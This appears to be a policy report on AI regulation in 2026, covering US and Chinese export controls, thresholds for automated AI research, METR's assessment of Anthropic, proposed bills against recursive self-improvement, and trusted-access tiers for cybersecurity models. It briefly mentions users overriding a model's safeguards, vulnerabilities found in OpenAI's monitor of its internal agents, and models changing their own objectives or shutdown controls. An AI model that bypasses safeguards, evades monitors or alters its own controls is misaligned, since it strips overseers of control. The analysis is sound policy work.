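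Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded and quotes the new administration's complaint that it had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) instead describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the list no longer had a working entry for AI models when the government next wanted to restrict one.

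The rule covered model weights but not ordinary use of a model. Sending weights abroad is a distinct event, like shipping a machine, and anyone who receives them can run the model without its maker's safeguards. A customer who sends a question to a model on the company's computers never receives the weights.

### The letter that took Fable and Mythos offline

The US ban on Mythos 5 in June 2026 was an export control, and it also covered Fable 5, which was open to the general public. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before the company gave any foreign person access to either model. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

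The letter came within days of Fable's public release. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model emerging US rules impact global access to frontier AI* (2026), the department cited reports that users could override Fable's safeguards and use it to generate cyber threats, and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. An American shop owner who used the coding agent for repairs lost access, as did any foreign intruder using it for break-ins.

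It is less clear who prompted the order. Mayer Brown cites public reports that an American company had warned senior officials about a way to bypass the safeguards. S&P Global reports that BIS's under secretary, Kessler, would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from the government's own evaluation of the risks.

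On 26 June, Commerce allowed certain trusted partners, including organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, to use Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

The letter doesn't fit any of the three kinds of trigger well. It named two models without setting a performance figure or describing a design purpose. One of its legal grounds was a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was an end-use control, a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. But the letter covered every foreign person anywhere, whatever their intended use, so Commerce had in effect used an end-use power to restrict a capability. Mayer Brown calls the letter's reach "without precedent", though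 it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern.

The legal dispute was mainly about whether access is an export. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if there is a "release" of the technology. Someone who uses Fable sees the model's answers but not its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review points out that BIS had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. BIS gave advice to that effect in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would hardly be needed if BIS already had that power.

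The best argument for Commerce is that *distillation*, training a new model on another model's answers, can pass on some of the ability without the weights. The Harvard Law Review doubts this is enough, because people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as a release of its source code. The comparison is fair as law but weaker as a guide to policy, since distillation may be cheap enough to matter even if old software rules did not foresee it.

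Under another theory, which Harvard Law Review attributes to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, a single answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. The letter did not rely on this theory. This approach would restrict the harmful output without affecting the shop's repairs, but someone would have to judge each answer before the model sent it, which is the sorting problem that company filters already face.

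An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The episode shows that the American government can make a company withdraw a widely used model within hours. It is little evidence of whether such a limit can last, since this one ended in under three weeks. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical parameters for worrying models in the kind of temporary category it used for the satellite software. Developers would then know in advance which abilities would trigger a control.

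### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry invited comments on a proposal, Announcement No. 48, to add 40 technologies to the country's export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. Exporters would need a licence for technologies listed as restricted and could not export those listed as prohibited.

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) sets out the draft's annex item by item, and the Chinese journalist Rong Zhihui (2026), in *China's “AI Ban” Shakes the World*, gives more of the figures for agents. The entries most relevant to general-purpose models and their uses are these:

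| Technology | What brings it under the draft | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Any one of: at least 10^26 training operations; at least 2 trillion parameters; a global top-10 position | Restricted |
| Large models offered as a service | Training on China's "important data" | Restricted |
| Large models offered as a service | Training on China's "core data" | Prohibited |
| Agents | High performance, such as planning jobs of at least 20 steps | Restricted |
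| Agents specially or mainly used for critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work | The same high performance | Prohibited |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | The function itself | Restricted |
| AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | The function itself | Prohibited |

The draft uses both performance figures and functions. It also restricts models based on their training data, regardless of size or skill. A small model trained on core data would be prohibited, presumably because the government fears that the model could reveal what it learned.

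The two cybersecurity entries come close to distinguishing between patching software and breaking into it. They would restrict technology for finding bugs and prohibit technology for generating malicious code. Chinese researchers who write exploits to test patches could therefore face the problem that the Wassenaar states tried to solve in 2017. It is also unclear whether a general-purpose model that can do both jobs counts as "technology" under either entry.

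The agent entry is more precise than most definitions of autonomy. According to Rong, it restricts an agent that meets any one of three sets of thresholds. The first covers an agent that can break a job into at least 20 linked subtasks, with 80% accuracy in dividing the job and 90% success on the subtasks. The second covers at least 60 agents working together, with limits on how much longer they take than a single agent and how often they disagree. The third covers an agent that can use at least 200 outside tools, choose the right one 90% of the time and combine three or more of them with 90% success.

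These figures are less demanding than they sound. If an agent succeeds at each subtask 90% of the time and its failures are independent, it will finish a job of 20 subtasks at the first attempt only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 99% per subtask, it would finish about 82% of the time. Both agents would be restricted, although the second is far more useful. An exporter could also argue about which subtasks to test, since an agent that succeeds at 92% of simple web repairs may manage only 70% of repairs to an old banking program.

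A separate set of conditions applies to agents that make fast decisions in changing situations. An agent is covered only if it meets all of them, which include responding within 200 milliseconds, controlling at least ten units and beating 90% of people on standard game tests. Rong thinks the engines behind programs that play video games such as *StarCraft II* could be covered. The games could still be exported, but the decision-making technology might need a licence because an army could use it to direct drones.

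CCTV News's *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions on the Catalogue* (2026) quotes a promise to remove technologies that are no longer advanced. To keep it, the ministry would have to keep revising the fixed figures, as the United States did with supercomputers. The ministry has revised the catalogue several times since 2001, so the promise is credible, but the 10^26 figure could still become outdated quickly.

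The consultation closed on 15 November. Token Runner had found no amended draft or final catalogue when it checked the ministry's pages on 28 October. But one duty took effect immediately. Until a final version applies, a company must register before it transfers a listed technology abroad, licenses it to a foreign user or comes under foreign control. The company must state on the registration form who will receive the technology and what it is for, but registering does not give it a licence. The state-media account Yuyuan Tantian reports in *What Is China's “AI Ban” About?* (2026) that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two leading Chinese AI companies, have registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing.

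The inclusion of foreign control reflects the case of Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to the American company Meta. The Chinese government blocked the sale in April 2026, and Manus abandoned it in August. Rong argues that the case pushed the government to write down which technologies it wants to keep, so that companies learn of a prohibition before they sign a deal.

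### A model that drops from 8th to 12th

The top-10 test is meant to avoid outdated figures, because a rank doesn't need raising as models improve. Suppose a Chinese company trains a closed model on 50 trillion tokens. The model has 1.5 trillion parameters and uses 60 billion of them for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training takes about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. The model is below both size limits, but its technology is restricted because it ranks 8th in the world on a leading public evaluation.

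Over the next three months, four foreign companies release better models and the Chinese model drops to 12th. The draft uses a model's rank at the time of export, so the company can now send the weights to a customer abroad without a licence, unless another part of the draft covers the model. Its weights haven't changed, so it still has all the abilities it had when it ranked 8th, including any that could help somebody break into a power station.

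Whether this is a fault depends on the aim. If the government wants to keep China's most advanced know-how at home, dropping the restriction makes sense, because a foreign buyer can now get something better elsewhere. If it wants to prevent dangerous use, rank is a poor guide, because a hospital's computers may be no safer in April than they were in January. The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and loss of control over AI, but it also promises to drop technologies simply because they are no longer advanced.

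A model's rank also depends on which evaluation is used. The annex refers to mainstream public evaluations, which often disagree. Our model might rank 8th for programming and 15th for general conversation, and its maker would prefer the second list. A company that wants to export without a licence could also withhold its results or wait for a rival's next release to lower its model's rank. By contrast, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations stays restricted even if it falls to 40th place, because meeting any one test is enough.

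The draft also leaves a gap for open models. Rong lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, as below the size limit but in the global top 10. DeepSeek has published the model's weights, and the draft excludes technology that is already public. New open releases would go through an automatic licence that normally allows export as soon as the company reports it. Anyone who wanted to modify a strong Chinese model and remove its safeguards could therefore download one. The draft would mainly restrict closed models, such as Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has over 2 trillion parameters.

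### One agent for a shop and a power grid

Function matters most in the entry for prohibited agents. Suppose a Chinese company builds a version of the coding agent that can divide a job into 25 subtasks with 85% accuracy and complete 92% of them. The company first adapts the agent to repair online shops. It later connects the same agent to the software of China's power grid, gives it the grid's procedures and sells that version to the grid's operator. A foreign buyer then asks for a copy.

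| What the foreign buyer asks for | Reaches the performance level? | Likely status under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| The shop version | Yes | Restricted |
| The grid version | Yes | Prohibited |
| A weaker grid version that can plan only 15 steps and meets no other figure | No | Outside both entries for agents |
| The shop version, which the buyer plans to connect to a power grid | Yes | Unclear |

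The first two versions may run on identical weights. Yuyuan Tantian explains the difference by saying that how strictly the government regulates a technology depends on where it is used and for whom. The prohibition depends on both performance and function, so it doesn't cover every simple program in a power station or every strong agent. Combining the two criteria is sensible, but it requires the exporter to assess both correctly.

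The last row is hard to classify because the annex's phrase "specially or mainly used for" can be read in two ways. If it means only the purpose the seller built the agent for, the shop version is restricted but not prohibited, whatever the buyer plans. If it also covers the buyer's use, the sale may be prohibited, but only if the seller finds out about that use. The word "mainly" is also a problem, because an agent that works for 1,000 shops and one grid is mainly a shop agent, even though an error at the grid could do far more damage.

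The phrase may also refer only to China's own infrastructure. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes the prohibited agents as those serving "key national information infrastructure". On that reading, the rule would protect information about Chinese systems that an agent could reveal, and an agent built for a foreign grid could fall outside it. Regulators could then settle most cases using the company's design records and customer list, without guessing what a foreign buyer intended.

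The distinction is easiest to enforce when the grid version is a separate product with its own files, tools and contract. It is harder to enforce if one agent can read a manual and adapt to a new workplace. The buyer could then take the shop version abroad under licence and give it the grid's manuals there, with no second export for an official to review. A better general-purpose agent needs less special design, so more of its sensitive uses would begin after export.

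### What has to cross the border

The Chinese draft differs most from the American letter in what counts as an export. According to Xinhua's *Commerce Ministry Explains the Catalogue Revision* (Xie and Huang, 2026), the ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A company that installs a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad is exporting it. Installing one on the company's own cloud abroad also counts, but may qualify for an automatic licence because the company keeps more control. Offering one through an API (a connection that lets other programs send it requests), an app, a website or an online software service does not count.

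A foreign company can therefore keep using a restricted Chinese model over the internet, which protects Chinese AI companies' sales. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also describes the proposal as a limit on transferring the technology that doesn't cover API access. The ministry's explanation refers to restricted models, so it leaves unclear whether a company could offer a prohibited grid agent to foreign customers over the internet.

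The exclusion leaves misuse through the API to other rules. Someone abroad could ask the 8th-ranked model to find a memory bug and write an exploit that could reach a computer anywhere. The model's weights would stay in China, and no export would take place. Only the company's own filters or some other law could prevent such misuse.

The American letter cut off that stranger, but it also cut off everyone else. A control on weights is easier to apply because the weights are a file, and a company knows when it sends one. But the government has only one chance to apply it, because it can't recall a copy that a foreign customer has already modified. A company that keeps the weights can withdraw access at any time, but to stop one stranger without stopping the shop owner, it has to know which of them is making the request.

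## Automated AI research, where permitted and forbidden work are closest

When one of an AI company's own engineers asks an AI to make training code run faster, knowing who is asking doesn't help decide whether the AI should do it. The engineer is allowed to see the code, and making it faster is part of the job. Some legislators still want to restrict this work when AI does it, because it could lead to *recursive self-improvement*, in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next.

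Faster research could bring AI's benefits sooner, but it could also make AI more helpful for weapons and cyberattacks before governments and companies have safeguards ready. Fewer people might also understand how a new model was developed. A limit on automated research would have to work inside a few companies that compete on how fast their models improve.

### A faster matrix routine

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli describes progress in AI software as trying ideas and seeing which work. Researchers think of the ideas and write code to test them, and computers run the tests. Much of this work is programming, preparing data and reading results, which people also do at banks and drug companies.

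Suppose an engineer asks the coding agent for a routine that multiplies large matrices in 80% of the usual time. A weather service whose forecasting model is a neural network might spend 60% of its computing time on such multiplications. With the new routine, a forecast that took an hour takes about 53 minutes. An AI company might spend 80% of its training time on the same multiplications, so the routine shortens a 100-day training run to 84 days. The company can release its next model 16 days earlier or use those days to train it further.

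The routine's code doesn't have to refer to weather or language. A reviewer might guess its purpose from the sizes of the matrices, but the engineer can ask for a version that handles many sizes, as good software libraries do. The weather service might also publish its routine, and the AI company could then download it. Even a filter that interpreted the request perfectly would have allowed the work, because the agent did it for a permitted purpose.

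Safety research causes the same difficulty inside the company. Someone who studies why a model deceives its users needs to train models, clean data and run experiments. A ban on automated AI research that covered this work would slow the search for safeguards. But if the ban exempted it, an engineer could honestly describe a cheaper training method as a way to run more safety experiments, and the company could then use the method for everything else.

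A large training run is easier to recognise than a matrix routine because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks and somebody has to approve the cost. But a rule about large runs would cover runs whose code was written entirely by people, and it would miss agents that do months of research without starting a large run.

### Five times the cost, or twice the progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research doesn't require anyone to sort one task from another. Under version 3.4 of its policy, one of the two ways to reach the threshold is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those employees cost.

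The second way is a "dramatic acceleration", meaning that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress. The new rate must be double both the rate the company would otherwise expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models built without much help from AI. Automation, rather than more staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

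Doubling the rate of progress means making two ordinary years of progress in one. In the policy's example, a company normally triples its training compute in a year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. A company progressing twice as fast gains 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year, not 18-fold. If its compute still only triples, its algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient (3 × 27 = 81), which would normally take three years.

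Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers themselves would have to speed up even more, because they need computers to test their ideas and faster thinking and coding only help up to a point. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the computing power stays fixed, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then allows for good ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at a very uncertain tenfold speed-up. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

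The amount of code is another sign of acceleration. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, the gain from coding agents is still more than twofold for each researcher in all of Kwa's economic models. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption is generous, since AI-written code can easily be longer than necessary.

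Anthropic's first test is a capability threshold, but its second measures the rate of progress at a whole company. The same model could double that rate at a company with plenty of spare chips and hardly change it at a company without them. OpenAI's 2025 framework also includes a much higher rate. One way to reach its Critical level for self-improvement is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company that had doubled its rate of progress could therefore meet Anthropic's second test and still be far from the rate in OpenAI's framework.

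### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on Anthropic's rate of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment between August and October. They held some fifteen interviews at Anthropic and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

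METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. In the main published measurement, scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

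| Calculation | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR suggests the figure may be lower when it includes all developers because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because the company's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Many of the benchmarks are also becoming too easy to distinguish between the best models.

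The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. A regulator without access to unreleased models would therefore have had a harder time seeing the acceleration.

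METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the earlier rate, rather than 1.9 times. METR thinks other factors probably influenced the first speed-up in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Tripling progress takes about 7.4 times the labour if computing power stays the same, but only three times the labour if computing power also triples. If Tadepalli is right, limiting computing power for research would slow AI progress more than METR's attribution suggests. Chips are also easier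 to count than automated tasks.

Most of the evidence that could settle this is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. That reason is plausible and fits the purpose of the threshold, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

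METR's earlier reviews give some reason to trust its independence. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Anthropic's existing models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but found that the company's February report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do the whole job.

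By August, the disagreement was about a much smaller difference. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report added that the company might plausibly exceed that factor. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

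No available measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2, and choosing a different baseline changes the result by far more than 0.03. Better tests may not come soon enough to help, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A threshold like this can prompt closer scrutiny, but it is a poor basis for a rule that takes effect at an exact figure.

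### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, in documents for investors rather than in a safety report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of these documents. In the original, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that it had met the threshold.

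But the day before, Anthropic had published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. In this document, which describes the model's abilities and risks, the company wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. It added that the model did not seem close to replacing all of the company's research staff.

The two statements are compatible because the card covered one model and the filing covered the company's progress. Anthropic based the filing's conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall pace, not on observations of current models. The policy allows this because either an expected or an observed doubling counts.

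Counting expectations makes sense when the evidence arrives late. By the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind it is months old and the next model may be nearly finished, so anyone who waits for proof will apply the safeguards too late. But outsiders with the right data could check a doubling that had already happened, whereas to check an expectation they would need the forecasts behind it. Anthropic has not published which models it had in mind, how much faster it expects progress to be, or when.

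Cotra, who also works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, had already concluded on 6 November that Anthropic was past the threshold. That conclusion does not show who was right in August, because the company's models and its use of them had changed since July.

Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop automating its research, but the policy calls for ambitious work on security, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and reports that outsiders review. Anthropic also plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it logs all critical development work and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Its promises to delay development depend partly on what competitors do. The pause on general releases that Anthropic announced on 30 November addresses a different danger, because a company can speed up its research with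 models it never releases.

### What the bills would restrict

Legislators have proposed stricter limits on automated research than the companies' own. Bills to ban superintelligent AI exist in both the United States and Britain (Perrigo 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the broadest American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

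The bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The ban depends on what a system can do, so it applies whether an AI company uses the system to design its next model or a shop owner uses it to fix a failing test.

In an opinion piece for Reason, Del Schlangen objects that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already have. Its sponsors said in September that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Lawyers could argue over whether doubling progress counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but AI that can "automate" research is covered too. Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties would cover both reckless and intentional violations, and that the bill does not define recursive self-improvement.

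The objection to the wording is strong. Researchers have long used simple programs to try out training settings automatically, and a court would have to decide whether automating one step counts as automating the process. If it does, the ban could cover software that nobody considers dangerous. If only automating the whole process counts, Mythos 5.2 might fall outside this part of the phrase, though it could still count as greatly accelerating research.

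This objection is weaker against the bill's purpose. The sponsors want to pause advanced AI now, so a rule that exempted all current models would defeat their aim. They think AI threatens humanity's existence, and they compare their penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. An announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes the target as "machines humans cannot control". If the danger is that severe, it is reasonable to restrict an ability before anyone uses it. Anthropic has admitted that it noticed a past acceleration only afterwards, so a rule that applied only after proof of faster progress could come too late.

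The sponsors' argument doesn't require banning everyone from possessing such a system, though. A narrower rule could cover the companies with enough chips to use one for frontier research and exempt the shop owner.

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which might attract Republican votes. It would target an activity, so its reach would depend on how that activity is defined. If the definition covers only an AI system improving itself with no person involved, a company could avoid the ban by having an employee approve each step. If it covers using AI for much of the work of building better AI, the ban would apply to what leading companies already do every day, including the matrix routine.

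Representative Ro Khanna has planned a similar ban in the Human Control Over AI Act, according to a summary he gave to CNBC (Stan 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*). Until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity, the act would forbid models that recursively improve themselves. It would also forbid models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The second ban looks easier to enforce, because a company can identify the files that control shutdown and record every change to them. Work such as speeding up matrix multiplication doesn't change those files.

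The sponsors of the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act explain in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own and test for this before models are released. Federal evaluators could also request companies' internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI does without human review. The bill would not forbid anything, but it could give officials some of what Anthropic removed from METR's report. However, it builds on testing agreements between companies and the government, so a company without such an agreement might avoid the requests.

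On 7 December, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would set limits by computing power instead. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the act would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving companies can devote to recursive self-improvement. The state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that a package introduced that day includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

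| Proposal | What it targets | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ability: the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, among other traits | A ban on having the system at all |
| Casar's narrower ban | Activity: recursive self-improvement | A ban until people have better control |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Activity: self-improvement, and models changing their own objectives or controls | A ban until safeguards exist and an agency approves |
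| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Ability and activity, with trends in both | Tests and requests for company figures |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act | Activity, measured by its share of computing power | A cap that officials revise each quarter |

A cap on computing power is easier to check than a ban on a kind of research, but it still requires classifying the work. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and may use 20% of them for self-improvement. It could record the matrix routine's tests as work to cut the cost of serving customers, which would be partly true. If the company then bought another 100,000 chips, it could use twice as many for self-improvement unless officials lowered the cap. A limit on all computing power used for research would be harder to evade, though it would also slow safety research and work on harmless products.

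None of these proposals bans a company from exceeding a given rate of progress. Such a ban would work badly as a criminal law, because an engineer could not know on a particular day whether the year's progress would be too fast. Officials could still use the rate as a reason to lower a cap, since an error of a few tenths in the rate would matter less there.

### Human approval of research decisions

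Another approach would let AI do the research but require people to approve its decisions. How much this slows research depends on how long people take. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of work, and people must do 20 of them, including choosing the question and judging the results. If agents do the other 80 hours ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than five times as fast. People would have to do more than 50 of the 100 hours to keep the speed-up below twofold however fast the agents become.

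A rule that requires only a signature barely slows research, because signing could take ten minutes while agents do everything else. A company could also run many projects at once and have the same people approve all of them, giving each less attention.

METR's findings suggest that keeping people in charge of the main decisions would not have prevented the recent acceleration. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but progress had still roughly doubled. People can choose every research direction and still go much faster because agents write and test the code.

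Approval is more promising as a guard against sabotage or mistakes, but the volume of work is a problem. If an engineer once spent an hour a day reviewing code, reviewing eight times as much with the same care would take the whole working day. Anthropic warns in its filing that it may "lose visibility" into some processes as Claude speeds up its work. It plans to have AI search the logs, which would help with the volume, but the searching models might share the faults of the models they watch. Monitoring systems can also have ordinary vulnerabilities. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, found some in the system that OpenAI used until July 2026 to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems.

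It would be more practical to require careful approval for a few decisions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run, giving agents access to a new system or changing the monitoring itself. Each leaves a record, and a reviewer doesn't have to decide whether a matrix routine is for weather or for AI. The approver needs real power to refuse, as do the people who review Maven's targets. An employee whose company is racing to release a model may lack that power. Khanna's proposal to place independent auditors inside the companies, reporting directly to a federal agency, would at least give the decision to someone with less to gain from a faster release.

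## Limits on who may use a model and with what access

Knowing who is asking can help an AI company judge whether someone wants to fix a software vulnerability or exploit it. AI companies have therefore started to check who sends a request as well as its content, and to give some people more help than others. Checking identity is of little use when a company's own engineer asks for faster training code.

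These rules combine the two approaches. A company first decides whether a model needs restricting, often by using a capability threshold. It then decides what the model may do based on who the user is, where the model is running and which tools it has.

### Exemptions from the biology filters

Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its classifiers for biological and chemical weapons. Suppose a vaccine researcher and an amateur with a grudge ask the same question about how a virus infects lung cells. The classifier blocks both because the questions are identical. If Anthropic has vetted the researcher and exempted that account, only the researcher gets an answer.

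Exempting selected researchers lets Anthropic keep a broad filter without losing the users who most need the blocked answers. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected Fable 5's filters to trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. But that average includes many users who never ask about biology, and a virologist might trigger the filters every day. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity restrictions still in place.

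Vetting is better at screening out novices than experts. Few people with only a basic technical education could show that they work in a virology laboratory. But Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers well-funded teams that may have help from recent PhDs from leading universities, and on an application form such a team could look just like a legitimate laboratory. At that threshold, Anthropic plans to filter more kinds of request and to advise governments on early detection of the most likely routes to such weapons.

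### Who got Mythos, and when

Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview through a programme for securing widely used software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

By June 2026 the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then gave access to about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

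This test concerns the applicant, so Anthropic can apply it once, without judging whether each search for a bug is defensive. But it wouldn't reveal a partner's dishonest employee who used the model to look for flaws in someone else's software.

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that were both strong and precise, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built them. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. The company seems to have put strength ahead of precision at first, since the early filters reacted even to a harmless question about protein.

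Access to the less restricted models has widened since. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how Anthropic let business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches. Offering a model only through such a tool limits what customers can do with it, although somebody could still scan a public library they don't maintain and keep the list of bugs. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest version is still restricted to vetted organisations, but its price starts at $8 per million input tokens, compared with $25 for Mythos Preview. For a small security team, the vetting may now be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

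### OpenAI's levels of trusted access

OpenAI opened its programme to individuals from the start. The February rules in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) let individuals verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and let security teams ask for an invitation to use more permissive models.

In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that OpenAI had trained to refuse less security work. In August the company added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported. The rules that OpenAI now publishes include these:

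| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Any user | Individuals and organisations | Businesses, not individuals |
| Typical work | Reviewing and patching code | Analysing malicious software, assessing reported flaws, checking patches | Authorised test attacks, controlled vulnerability research |
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
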